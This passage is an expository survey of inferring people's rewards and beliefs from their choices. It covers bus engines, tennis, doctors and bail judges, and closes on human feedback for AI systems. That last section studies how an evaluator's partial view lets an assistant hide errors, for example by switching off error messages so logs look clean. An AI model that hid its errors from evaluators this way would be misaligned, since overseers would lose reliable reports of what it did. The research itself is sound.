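The value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so every policy the person passed over gives a linear inequality, because the one they followed must have been worth at least as much to them. There are infinitely many alternatives, so Choi and Kim compare the person's policy only with slight variations of it. One of their test problems is a small maze in which an agent can ask a priest which of two places is heaven and which is hell. The most direct way to list the variations gives about 4.6 quadrillion of them. A theorem from Kaelbling and colleagues reduces the list to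 3,260, and a computer then finds a reward in about six seconds.

### Known beliefs still leave a range of rewards

Another of their test problems shows how much the inequalities leave undetermined. An agent stands in front of two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for each time the agent listens for the tiger. Listening gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. The best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, which makes it 97 per cent sure where the tiger is, and then open the other door. A new round then begins.

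Suppose an observer sees this policy and knows everything except the value of the prize. If the prize were worth less than about 5.7, the agent would do better to listen again at a lead of two, and if it were worth more than about 31.7, the agent would open a door at a lead of one. Any value in between produces the same behaviour, so the observer can't narrow the range by watching longer.

Choi and Kim use the same problem to show that two reward functions with similar values can lead to different behaviour. Lowering the prize from 10 to 5.68 leaves the best policy unchanged. Keeping the prize at 10 but giving listening a reward of 3.05 produces values slightly closer to the true ones overall, but the best policy for those values is worth only 1.02 under the true reward, compared with 1.93 for the original policy.

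Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, so Choi and Kim prefer those that make the person's policy beat the alternatives by a wide margin and that have few non-zero entries. The observer supplies these preferences, so they are not evidence about the person. In four of the five test problems, the chosen reward led to behaviour as good as the expert's. In the fifth, where a rover decides which rocks to sample, the policy computed from the chosen reward scored 13.42 lower than the expert's on the true reward. The two policies scored equally well on the chosen reward, so nothing in the expert's behaviour showed that this reward was wrong.

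An agent that chooses by softmax sometimes opens a door at a lead of one. How often it makes this mistake depends on the prize's value, so the observer no longer sees the same record for every value between 5.7 and 31.7.

### A manager who cannot see the engine's condition

*Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chang, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) combines softmax choice with hidden states and does not assume that the observer knows the dynamics. In its example, the manager of a bus fleet decides each month whether to give an engine regular maintenance or replace it. He and the observer both see the mileage, but neither can see whether the engine is in good or bad condition. Each month the manager also has passing reasons that the observer cannot see, so his choices look like softmax to the observer.

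The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the record, is a sum of two parts:

Σ log Pr(next mileage | history) + Σ log P(action | belief, mileage)

The first part depends only on the dynamics, which here include how mileage varies with the engine's condition, while the second also depends on the reward. Chang and colleagues therefore estimate the model in two stages. They first find the dynamics that make the mileage records most probable, and use those dynamics to compute the manager's belief about every engine in every month. They then hold those beliefs fixed and look for the costs that make his choices most probable. For each guess at the costs, the algorithm solves the manager's planning problem and adjusts the guess in the direction that improves the fit. They prove that this search converges, though possibly to a local maximum.

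The estimates for real buses show how beliefs about the engine change. The model counts mileage in units of 2,500 miles. A bus with a good engine adds two units in 59 per cent of months and one unit in 34 per cent. With a bad engine, the figures are 6 and 76 per cent. A good engine has a 5 per cent chance of going bad each month.

Suppose the manager is 90 per cent sure that an engine is good. After a month in which the bus adds only one unit, he should be 76 per cent sure. A second such month should lower his confidence to 56 per cent, and a third to 35 per cent. If the bus then adds two units, his confidence should rise to 80 per cent. The observer can calculate these beliefs from the mileage log.

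### What the theorem requires

Chang and colleagues prove that the data identify the hidden dynamics and the remaining rewards, meaning that unlimited data would leave only one answer, if the observer knows five things:

- the manager's starting belief;
- the number of hidden states, here two;
- the discount factor;
- the distribution of the manager's passing reasons, including their scale;
- the reward of one reference action in every hidden state.

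The proof also assumes that the passing reasons do not carry over from month to month except through what everyone can see. A technical condition on the dynamics excludes cases in which, after a given signal, the engine's earlier condition does not affect its next one. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the result holds when the number of hidden states is unknown. They suggest choosing the number from expert knowledge, such as the recognised stages of a cancer, or trying several numbers to see which best explains the behaviour.

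Once the observer has the dynamics, recovering the reward takes four steps. Let b be the manager's belief together with the current mileage, and let a₀ be the reference action.

1. The choice frequencies give the differences in value between actions: log P(a | b) − log P(a₀ | b) = Q(b, a) − Q(b, a₀).
2. The known reward for a₀ gives the value of that action. If the passing reasons average zero and have the standard scale, Q(b, a₀) = R(b, a₀) + γ E[Q(b′, a₀) − log P(a₀ | b′)], where b′ is next month's belief and mileage. Because γ is below 1, exactly one function satisfies this equation.
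3. Adding the differences from step 1 gives the value of every other action. Subtracting the discounted value of what comes later leaves that action's immediate expected reward.
4. The expected reward is an average over good and bad engines, weighted by the belief. Two months with the same mileage but different beliefs give two equations, which the observer can solve for the two rewards.

The last step is possible here because the observer has already computed the belief and can divide it out of the product of belief and reward. In the earlier choice between a sure option and an unseen one, the observer could learn only that product, so this step was impossible.

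The part of the theorem about the dynamics seems to need more than the listed conditions. Chang and colleagues argue that two periods of data are enough. A simple counterexample has one action, two hidden states and two possible signals, and the probabilities of the next signal and next state depend only on the current hidden state. Each hidden state can lead to four combinations of next signal and next state, so there are six free probabilities in all. Two periods of signals have four possible outcomes, whose probabilities supply only three independent numbers. If every record starts from the same belief, two periods therefore cannot determine the dynamics. If that belief also makes the two hidden states equally likely, swapping their labels, "good" and "bad", throughout would not change the probability of any signal.

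The gap closes in this two-state case if records start from different known beliefs and the two engine conditions produce different signals. Chang and colleagues' simulated buses do start from different beliefs. Their model also assumes that a replaced engine is good, which determines which hidden state is labeled "good". The gap doesn't affect the four steps for recovering the reward, because they begin after the observer has the dynamics.

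### Choosing the reference reward

The reference reward is the hardest of the five conditions to check. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong value produces wrong rewards while the model still fits the choices perfectly. If a manager thinks only about the current month and replaces bad engines half the time, maintaining and replacing them must be worth the same to him. An observer who assumes maintenance costs 1 will conclude that replacement also costs 1, and one who assumes 10 will conclude 10.

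Rawat and Rust describe a reward that fits any behaviour, the logarithm of how often the person takes each action. If the manager maintains an engine 99 per cent of the time, maintaining gets a reward of about −0.01 and replacing gets −4.6. The future is then worth the same whatever he does, so he has no reason to plan, and softmax choice reproduces his behaviour exactly. Under the same reward, he would go on choosing the same way if engines started to last twice as long, whereas a real manager would presumably change his habits.

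Some settings have a natural reference reward. Rawat and Rust cite a study of serialised fiction in which readers decide after each episode whether to buy the next. A reader who gives up gets nothing more from the story, so the researchers set the reward for leaving at zero. For the buses, Chang and colleagues instead assume that maintenance costs rise in proportion to mileage, at one rate for good engines and another for bad ones. Maintenance is therefore free for an engine with no miles on it, and this zero cost serves as the reference. If maintenance also has a fixed monthly cost, leaving it out of the model will distort the estimates.

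According to Rawat and Rust, some predictions about new situations are the same under every reward that fits the data, so an observer can make those predictions without knowing which reward is correct.

### Why the manager must know how engines wear

The observer uses the mileage record to estimate how engines wear, then assumes that the manager updates his beliefs using the same estimates. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. Without it, the observer could still learn how engines wear but could not compute the manager's beliefs about them.

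Suppose the manager ignores monthly mileage and knows only that engines go bad over time. After the three short months in the earlier example, he thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that the engine is bad, but the observer calculates that he must think the chance is 65 per cent. Suppose also that his choices show he expects the possible fault to add $26 to next month's costs. The observer will conclude that the manager believes a bad engine costs an extra $40 a month, when he must actually believe it costs more than $110.

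In this extreme case, the observer might notice the mistake, because the manager would be no quicker to replace an engine after several short months. A manager who gives mileage some weight, but too little, is harder to detect, because the observer could explain much of his reluctance to replace engines by assigning lower costs to bad engines. Like the six assumptions behind hidden-state ignorance, the theorem allows the manager to be wrong about a particular engine but not about engines in general.

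### A long record and an unknown starting belief

The observer may not know what the manager believed when the record began. Chang and colleagues show that this matters less as the record grows. If the other four conditions hold, the set of estimates that fit the data shrinks to the true values.

People who see the same signals come to hold similar beliefs. Imagine two managers looking at the same bus. One is 99 per cent sure that the engine is good, and the other thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance. Over four months, the bus's mileage rises by two units, then one, then two, then two. By Chang and colleagues' estimates, the first manager should now be 94 per cent sure that the engine is good, and the second 92 per cent. Replacing the engine would have made their beliefs match at once, since both know that a new engine is good.

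The mathematical guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. Under it, each update multiplies the largest possible gap between two beliefs by a factor below 1. For a maintained engine with the estimated wear rates, that factor is about 0.987, so the guaranteed reduction is little more than 1 per cent a month. In practice, informative mileage readings close the gap much faster. In Chang and colleagues' simulations, eight periods of data were enough to bring the estimated dynamics close to the true ones.

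The guarantee also depends on the hidden state being able to change. An engine can go bad, and in the fitted model a bad engine has about a 1 per cent chance of recovering each month without replacement, so the person's original certainty fades. If the hidden fact never changes, like the position of a food truck during a lunch break, a person who begins with complete certainty keeps it. Two people with less extreme beliefs will come to agree only if they see enough evidence. If someone never looks behind the building, we can infer little about what they thought was there, even from a long record of their actions.

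### What the bus data show

Chang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data from 3,000 buses over 100 months. The largest error was 0.006 for the dynamics and 0.012 for the costs, and it made almost no difference whether the observer knew the starting beliefs. They also fitted an older model in which mileage is the whole state and nothing is hidden. It estimated a single maintenance cost rate of 1.1, although the true rates were 0.2 for good engines and 1.2 for bad ones, and its log-likelihood was 12.9 per cent worse. The simulated manager satisfied all the method's assumptions, so the test shows that the method works when they hold.

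The real data come from a 1987 study by John Rust, co-author of the 2026 survey. Chang and colleagues used only the buses with 1975 GMC engines. Low-mileage months tended to follow one another on these buses, which suggests that something lasting affected how far each bus travelled. Rust's model treats each month's mileage as independent of the previous month's, whereas a hidden engine condition can explain why low-mileage months cluster.

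| | Rust's model, nothing hidden | Chang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance cost rate, good engine | 1.2 (one rate for all engines) | 0.3 |
| Maintenance cost rate, bad engine | 1.2 (one rate for all engines) | 1.3 |
| Replacement cost | 10.90 | 9.74 |
| Log-likelihood | −4,495 | −3,819 |

Chang and colleagues report an improvement of 17.7 per cent, which is the difference of 676 divided by the new figure. Dividing by the old figure gives 15 per cent. The difference itself is more informative, and it is far too large to attribute to the new model's five extra parameters.

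Chang and colleagues express the costs in money by scaling them to the average replacement price, $7,513 in 1985 dollars. Maintaining an engine with 300,000 miles then costs about $28 a month if it is good and $120 if it is bad. The $28 figure is uncertain because the standard error of the good-engine rate is as large as the estimate.

The log-likelihood covers both mileage and the manager's choices, and mileage probably accounts for nearly all of it. The simulated buses give a rough idea of the proportions. The older model's estimates there imply that predicting a month's mileage contributes about −0.98 to the log-likelihood, or about −294,000 over 300,000 bus-months, out of a total of −301,750. If replacements are rare, the manager's choices account for only a few per cent of that total. In the same proportions, they would account for perhaps 100 to 200 of the 4,495 points in the real data.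 Even predicting every replacement perfectly could not then improve the log-likelihood by 676, so most of that gain must come from predicting mileage.

The better fit is therefore good evidence that the buses had some lasting, unrecorded condition that affected their mileage. It is much weaker evidence that the manager held the beliefs the model attributes to him. The condition might not concern the engine, since a bus that spends a year on a short route will also have a run of low-mileage months.

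Chang and colleagues attribute the pattern to route assignment, with buses whose engines seem worse getting less use. This is plausible but fits the model poorly. If someone at the depot gives a doubtful engine an easier route, that person already has information about the engine, perhaps from a mechanic. The belief then causes the low mileage, whereas in the model the low mileage is the evidence that produces the belief. The manager would know more than the observer, and the computed belief would describe what an outsider could conclude from the mileage log.

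Researchers could get better evidence about the manager's beliefs by reporting the log-likelihood of the replacement choices separately and checking whether the computed belief predicts those choices better than mileage and recent use alone. They could also test the computed belief directly against inspection records or the manager's own estimates of each engine's condition.

### Tennis servers: a known reward and unknown beliefs

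The earlier example of professional tennis instead uses a known reward, winning the game, to infer the server's beliefs about how likely he is to win the point with each serve direction. The state is the score, and the action is the direction of the serve.

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) uses records of serves to the receiver's left, right or body to test whether servers and receivers play the equilibrium that game theory predicts. In equilibrium, every serving strategy would give the server the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise he could gain by using the better one more often. Anderson and colleagues reject that prediction. They also calculate the best serving strategy for each player and find that it would significantly raise the chance of winning for most elite servers. Georgetown University's *GCER Spring/Summer 2021 Featured Research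 Profile* (2021) names Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic among those who could improve.

With the reward fixed, the observer can't attribute a poor choice of serve to a liking for serving to the left, and has to attribute it to mistaken beliefs or noise. For instance, the server might underrate the receiver's weakness against serves to the body. Explaining the choice by a mistaken belief still assumes that he plans well given what he believes. But he may know the odds and fail to work out the best mixture of serves. Or he may vary his serves to stop the receiver from adapting over the rest of the match, a benefit that a reward for winning the current game leaves out.

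Knowing the reward isn't enough to identify the beliefs without further assumptions either. If we ignore faults and second serves, the frequencies of the three directions give two independent numbers at each score, but the server has three beliefs, one about his chance of winning the point with each direction. We could assume that he expects a given direction to work as well at one score as at any other, which leaves only three unknown beliefs for the whole game.

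The tennis results also cast some doubt on the assumption that the bus manager knows how engines wear. Professional servers have played thousands of points, see the result of each one within seconds and have a lot of money at stake, yet most could apparently do better. A fleet manager replaces engines far less often and may wait years to find out whether he chose well.

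## Diagnosis and bail decisions: preferences read from one-off choices

The observer had to reconstruct a plan that stretched over years to learn what the bus manager cared about. Many decisions don't involve such a plan. When an emergency-room doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack, her decision doesn't affect whether the next patient is having one. The only hidden state is whether the current patient is having a heart attack.

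*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies how much an observer can learn about someone's values from a record of their yes-or-no decisions, such as diagnoses or bail rulings. Its approach, inverse decision theory, models a person who doesn't know the hidden state and makes one-off choices instead of planning.

### The doctor's threshold

The doctor can raise a false alarm by treating someone who is not having a heart attack, or miss a case by sending home someone who is. Let c be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − c the cost of a missed case. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c). Treating is therefore better when

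(1 − q)c < q(1 − c)

which simplifies to q > c. A doctor who thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm has c = 0.1, and treats everyone whose probability is above 10 per cent.

A full description of her costs would need four numbers, one for each combination of decision and condition. But her decisions depend only on how much worse each mistake is than the correct decision for the same patient. Doubling both differences wouldn't change her decisions, so the only number needed is the ratio of the two differences.

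The observer calculates q from each patient's records, and q varies from patient to patient. The value of q at which the doctor starts treating is c.

### Why hard cases reveal more

If every patient were either plainly healthy or plainly having a heart attack, all doctors would make the same decisions, and the observer would learn nothing about c. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of quarantining travellers during an outbreak. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a negative result from a perfect test. But people will disagree about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, and the observer can infer from their decisions how they weigh public health against individual freedom.

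Their main theorem gives the number of decisions an observer needs. Suppose the observer wants an estimate within ε of the true c, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Let p be the density of patients near the threshold, so that a band of width ε on either side contains at least a fraction pε of them. It is enough to see

log(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions. The proof is short. The observer needs one patient from the band just above c, whom the doctor treats, and one from the band just below, whom she doesn't. The chance that m patients all miss a given band is at most e^(−mpε), and with this many decisions that chance is no more than δ/2 for each band.

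If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If nine in ten patients are clear-cut cases and only the rest are spread evenly, the observer needs 738 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor, and that no amount of data is enough if every case is certain.

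The same reasoning helps explain why the observer of the tiger problem could only narrow the prize's value to between 5.7 and 31.7. Each time the agent listened, its belief jumped, skipping the values in between. The patients give the doctor a much finer range of beliefs.

The result about certain cases assumes that the doctor never slips. Under softmax choice, the log odds that she treats a patient are β(q − c), so an observer could infer both β and c from how often she slips on clear-cut cases. With β = 10 and c = 0.3, she would treat about 5 per cent of plainly healthy patients and turn away about one in 1,100 patients with obvious heart attacks. The inference relies on softmax describing her slips correctly, and Laidlaw and Russell find it unrealistic that a doctor would decide at random not to treat an obvious heart attack.

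### Doctors who ignore some of the evidence

Laidlaw and Russell also consider doctors who don't use all the available information. For example, a doctor in a busy emergency room might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the method still works, and the formula for the number of decisions keeps the same form. The observer replaces q with the probability of a heart attack given only blood pressure and heart rate.

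Suppose those two measurements put a patient's risk at 20 per cent, but an electrocardiogram raises it to 60 per cent. A doctor with c = 0.3 who ignores the electrocardiogram won't treat the patient. An observer who assumes she read it will conclude that her c is above 0.6, which would mean she minds false alarms more than missed cases. In the model, ignoring a test result is the same as never having seen it. Hidden-state ignorance can therefore cover some kinds of inattention, as long as the observer knows what the person attends to.

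If the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctor uses, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. It also grows in proportion to the number of measurements she uses, but only with the logarithm of the number available to her.

The theorem for this case also needs a technical condition to rule out coincidences. Laidlaw and Russell give an example with two measurements that are always both positive or both negative. One person looks only at the first measurement and has c = 0.4, while another looks only at the second and has c = 0.6. Each person's best rule is to say yes when their measurement is positive, so they always make the same decisions.

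Assuming that the doctor's decisions are close to the best ones isn't enough either. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if the observer knows only that the doctor's expected cost is within some margin of the minimum, even unlimited data can leave c uncertain. The observer also has to know what kind of imperfection to expect in the doctor's decisions.

### A doctor with the wrong base rate

All the positive results assume that the doctor and the observer both know how often each pattern of evidence goes with the disease. Even a doctor who ignores the electrocardiogram is assumed to set the right threshold for the measurements she does use. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that an observer would rarely know these frequencies in practice, and suggest estimating them from data. But that only solves the problem for the observer, because the doctor may still have the frequencies wrong.

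Suppose a disease affects 10 per cent of the patients who come to a clinic, but the doctor believes it affects 50 per cent. She reads every test correctly and thinks missing the disease is as bad as diagnosing it in a patient who doesn't have it.

Odds make the calculation simple. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and Bayes' rule becomes

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × L

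where L is the likelihood ratio, the number of times more likely the evidence is if the patient has the disease than if not.

1. The doctor starts from odds of 50/50, or 1. After the evidence, her odds are L.
2. She weighs the mistakes equally, so she treats when her odds are above 1, which means when L is above 1.
3. The true starting odds are 10/90, or 1/9. When L is 1, the true odds are still 1/9, which is a probability of 10 per cent.
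4. The observer, who uses the true base rate, sees her begin to treat at a probability of 10 per cent and concludes that c = 0.1.
5. The observer then calculates (1 − c)/c = 0.9/0.1 = 9, and decides that she thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

In general, the observer overstates the relative weight the doctor gives to a missed case by a factor equal to her starting odds divided by the true odds, here 1 ÷ (1/9) = 9. More data makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer, because the doctor's decisions fit c = 0.1 perfectly.

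An observer who suspects that a doctor's base rate is wrong and tries to infer it from her decisions cannot separate her beliefs from her rewards. Her decisions determine only her prior odds multiplied by the harm she assigns to a missed case relative to an unnecessary treatment. The doctors in this table all choose to treat the same patients.

| Base rate the doctor believes | Her starting odds | Cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm |
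|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 | 9 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 3 | 1/3 |

The difference matters once someone acts on the inference. For a patient with L = 3, the doctor thinks the probability of disease is 75 per cent and treats, but the true figure is 25 per cent, so by her own values she should not treat. A hospital that builds a decision aid with accurate probabilities and the inferred c of 0.1 will still recommend treatment, and will describe this as what the doctor wants.

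Telling her the true base rate would distinguish the two explanations. If she is nine times as worried about missed cases, she already uses the right base rate and will carry on as before. If she weighs the mistakes equally, she will now treat only when L is above 9.

Whether her mistake counts as ignorance depends on what she has had a chance to learn. A doctor in her first week at the clinic may reasonably have the wrong starting belief. If she still believes the rate is 50 per cent after learning how thousands of her patients turned out, she isn't updating by Bayes' rule. Her decisions on any given day would be the same in both cases.

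### Values and beliefs about groups

Laidlaw and Russell suggest using their method to check for unfair treatment. An observer could estimate c separately for patients with and without insurance. If the two estimates differ, the doctor may be applying different standards to the two groups. But the estimates will also differ if the doctor overestimates the base rate in only one group, even if she cares equally about everyone.

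The same difficulty arises in research on bail. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) estimate that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City comes from unequal treatment by judges rather than differences in misconduct risk. In a July 2020 draft, they define racial bias as coming from either preferences or inaccurate stereotypes. Judges can set the bar for release too high because they dislike a group or because they overestimate the danger it poses.

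### Can hidden information explain a judge's decisions?

Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, makes weaker assumptions than Laidlaw and Russell. The observer doesn't know what the judge has seen, so the test allows for any private information, such as something the judge noticed in the courtroom that isn't in the file. The test checks whether any combination of accurate beliefs, private information and preferences could explain the judge's decisions.

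Judges in New York's pretrial system are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Suppose a judge weighs the two possible mistakes, releasing someone who fails to appear and detaining someone who would have appeared, the same way for every defendant in some class, such as defendants of the same race. The judge then releases everyone in that class whose risk, given everything the judge knows, is below a single threshold. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, any group of released defendants will fail to appear at a rate no higher than the threshold, and any detained group would have failed to appear at a rate no lower than it. So within the class, no released group should have a higher failure rate than any detained group would have had.

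Rambachan calls a violation of this rule a misranking. If a judge's decisions contain a misranking, the judge cannot have both accurate beliefs and constant costs within the class, whatever the judge saw in court. If they contain none, some possible private information would make all the decisions sensible.

Detained defendants have no chance to miss their court date, so nobody observes how many of them would have missed it. Rambachan addresses this problem by comparing judges. New York assigns judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, so the judge a defendant gets is close to random.

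For example, suppose the most lenient judges release 95 of 100 low-risk defendants, and 5 of those released fail to appear. Even if the 5 detained defendants would all have failed to appear too, the total would be at most 10. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 4 fail to appear. At most 6 of the 20 this judge detained, or 30 per cent, would therefore have failed to appear. If 40 per cent of the high-risk defendants this judge releases fail to appear, the judge has misranked the two groups. The judge could have detained the same number of people and had fewer failures by detaining some of those high-risk defendants and releasing some of the low-risk ones.

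The test needs two kinds of assumption, and Rambachan proves that dropping either one makes mistakes undetectable:

- An exclusion assumption, which says that some recorded characteristics affect only the judge's estimate of risk and not the costs of a wrong decision. Otherwise a separate threshold for every type of defendant could explain almost any pattern of decisions.
- A limit on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear. Otherwise the judge might have known that every one of them would.

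### How many judges fail

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. These judges heard 243,118 of the 569,256 cases in the full sample, which covers 265 judges. The files contain so many combinations of characteristics that each covers only about four cases on average. So Rambachan trained a statistical model on defendants released by other judges and used it to sort defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. The test compares released defendants from the five riskier bands with detained defendants from the five safer bands.

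With 25 judges and a 5 per cent error rate, about one judge would fail by chance, so the last column of the table corrects for running many tests.

| Characteristics that may affect the judge's costs | Judges who fail, uncorrected | Judges who fail, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

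Rambachan summarises this as at least 20 per cent of judges in the city, but the figure covers only the 25 busiest. The last row has the most failures, even though letting the judge's costs depend on more characteristics should make decisions easier to explain. This is probably because Rambachan redid the risk bands within each combination of race and charge, so the rows don't compare the same groups of defendants.

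For the judges who fail, the largest misrankings all involve defendants in the two highest or two lowest bands of predicted risk. Rambachan also estimates what errors in belief would be needed to explain these judges' decisions. Wherever the estimates are clear, the judges underreact to differences in risk, treating the riskiest and safest defendants as more alike than they are.

Rambachan suggests that the same judges may also have useful information, missing from the files, about defendants in the middle bands. In simulations, replacing the judges' decisions with an algorithm's in only the highest and lowest bands never made the worst-case outcome worse, and sometimes improved it by 20 per cent. Replacing all their decisions could make it worse, depending on the weight given to the harm of detaining someone who would have appeared.

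### Ignorance of a defendant and ignorance of defendants

The test allows a judge to be ignorant of any fact about a particular defendant that isn't in the file. It requires only that the judge's probabilities be right on average for each type of defendant in the records. If the exclusion assumption holds, limited information about the defendant cannot fully explain why the five to eight judges fail. That counts against the fixed-prior version of hidden-state ignorance when the observer assumes that starting beliefs are accurate.

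The free-prior version can account for most of these failures by giving the judge a separate wrong starting belief about each type of defendant. But the judge can see the defendant's record of missed court dates. A judge who still underestimates the risk lacks either general knowledge of how such records predict behaviour or the ability to use it. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, point to people's difficulty with probabilities and inference, which would be a failure of reasoning. Rambachan mentions inattention as another possibility but does not test it.

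Judges may also not know the general pattern, because they never find out whether the people they detained would have come to court. A judge who wrongly thinks a type of defendant is dangerous and detains all of them will see no evidence against that belief.

The test can also miss mistakes. In one of Rambachan's examples, the true risks for two types of defendant are 80 and 20 per cent. On Rambachan's measure, a judge who believes they are 67 and 33 per cent underreacts by the same amount as one who believes they are 75 and 43 per cent. Because the measure compares beliefs about different types, it does not detect an error that multiplies all the odds by the same number.

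The doctor with the wrong base rate makes that error. She multiplies every patient's odds by nine, so she ranks her patients perfectly and would pass the test. So the judges who pass may have accurate beliefs, or they may badly misjudge the overall level of risk.

### Other explanations for a misranking

The exclusion assumption is the easiest part of the argument to attack. Rambachan makes clear that the method jointly tests accurate beliefs and the exclusion assumption, so a failure could mean that the assumption is false. A judge might release someone accused of a minor theft despite a long history of missed court dates, because jail would be out of proportion. The same judge might detain someone with a clean record who faces a very serious charge. Letting the judge's preferences differ between felonies and lesser charges accounts for some of this, but felonies range from theft to murder.

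The exclusion assumption also covers private information, which is allowed to change the judge's estimate of risk but not the costs. Suppose a judge learns in court that a defendant is the only carer for a small child, and releases the defendant for the child's sake. That decision has nothing to do with risk, so the test can count it as a mistake.

Judges may also care about more than missed court dates, so Rambachan repeated the analysis with an outcome that also includes being arrested again, and found similar results. This partly addresses the concern, but a new arrest for shoplifting still counts the same as one for assault.

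The comparison between judges could be wrong if defendants aren't randomly assigned to them. Rambachan's checks supported random assignment in every group except young Black defendants, and most of the largest misrankings involve Black defendants. But the checks found no problem when Rambachan grouped defendants by race and charge, and judges fail the test most often under that grouping. A different way of bounding the missing failure rates also gave similar results, so non-random assignment is unlikely to explain the main finding.

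Random slips are a more serious problem for using these results against hidden-state ignorance. Rambachan's model lets judges choose at random only when they are indifferent, whereas hidden-state ignorance allows softmax slips in any decision. A judge with no private information might know that one group has a 50 per cent risk of failing to appear and another has a 10 per cent risk. The judge means to detain the first group and release the second, but does the opposite one time in ten. The released members of the first group fail to appear at a rate of 50 per cent, while the detained members of the second would have failed at a rate of 10 per cent, so the judge's choices show a misranking even though the judge's beliefs are exactly right.

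Slips can also look like underreaction. This judge releases 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other. An observer who explains these decisions by wrong beliefs alone must conclude that the judge is indifferent between release and detention for both groups, and so thinks they are equally risky.

Release rates would help to tell slips from mistaken beliefs. Under softmax choice, the release rate of a judge with accurate beliefs should fall as risk rises above the threshold, with a single β determining how quickly. A judge who underestimates the risk associated with one characteristic, such as a history of missed court dates, should have a higher release rate for people with that characteristic than for others at the same risk. Fitting both models to each judge's decisions would show which explains them better.

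## Human evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did

The doctors and judges showed what they value through their own decisions, but people also show it when they compare things that others have done. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an evaluator looks at two examples of an AI system's behaviour and picks the better one. A program infers a reward from many of these choices, and developers train the system on that reward. Here the evaluator is the person whose values and beliefs matter, and the program is the observer.

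Evaluators often miss part of what the system did. A chatbot may answer from web pages that its user never opens, and an assistant that installs software may leave a log thousands of lines long. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats whatever the evaluator missed as a hidden state.

### An evaluator who reads the log

Let s be a course of events, meaning everything that happened from start to finish, and let G(s) be its return, the total reward along the way. The evaluator sees only a partial record o, such as a log file. From it she forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each course of events, and she values the record at its expected return:

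(BG)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

She compares two records by softmax choice, so the log odds that she prefers o to o′ are β[(BG)(o) − (BG)(o′)].

Lang and colleagues don't require the evaluator to reach this belief by Bayes' rule. Her probabilities only have to add up to one, so she may be gullible or too suspicious. But the observer must then know her final belief for every possible record. In the fixed-prior version, the observer needs only her starting belief and can compute the rest.

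If the evaluator saw everything, her choices would reveal the difference in return between any two courses of events. Unlimited comparisons would then determine the return up to an additive constant, which doesn't affect which outcome is best. An observer who wrongly assumes that she saw everything will learn to value events by how good they look to her rather than by their actual return.

### Two installations with the same log

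In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant can switch off error messages while it installs a program. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether the messages were on or off.

Suppose the evaluator reads such a log and thinks it 80 per cent likely that the messages were on. She gives a return of 5 to an installation with messages and −5 to one without, because she wants to hear about errors. Skipping the job, which the log would report, is worth 0 to her. The successful log is then worth

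0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3

With β = 1, she prefers it to the log of a skipped job about 95 per cent of the time. The observer can infer from that frequency that the weighted average of the two returns is 3, but not the value of either return.

| Return with messages on | Return with messages off | Expected return of the log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 0 | 15 | 3 |

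Every row predicts the same choices, no matter how many comparisons she makes. But if the developers trained the assistant on either of the last two rows, it would learn to switch the messages off every time.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Another return function fits all the evaluator's choices exactly when it equals

G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. Its expected value must be zero for every record she could see, and it must itself be a sum of rewards for individual states. In the table, G′ adds some amount t to the return with messages on and subtracts 4t from the return with messages off. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity.

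This ambiguity is more serious than the bonuses that cancel along a path, because here the best behaviour itself is in doubt.

A second evaluator with the same values but a different belief could allow the observer to identify the returns. If she thinks the messages are as likely to be off as on, the same log is worth 0 to her, and the only returns that fit both evaluators are 5 and −5. The bus manager's two months with the same mileage helped the observer in the same way. The method fails if the evaluators have different values, since the observer would then mistake that difference for the effect of a difference in belief.

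### When the ambiguity disappears

Even when two courses of events look the same to the evaluator, the evaluator's choices sometimes reveal the return of each. This can happen because the return is a sum of rewards, and the same rewards appear in other records.

For example, suppose an assistant may install program P, program Q, both or neither, and the log gives only the number of programs installed. The evaluator values P at 5 and Q at 1. When the log says "one", she is 80 per cent sure that it was P, so that log is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. A log that says "two" is worth 6. The observer now has two equations,

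0.8p + 0.2q = 4.2 and p + q = 6

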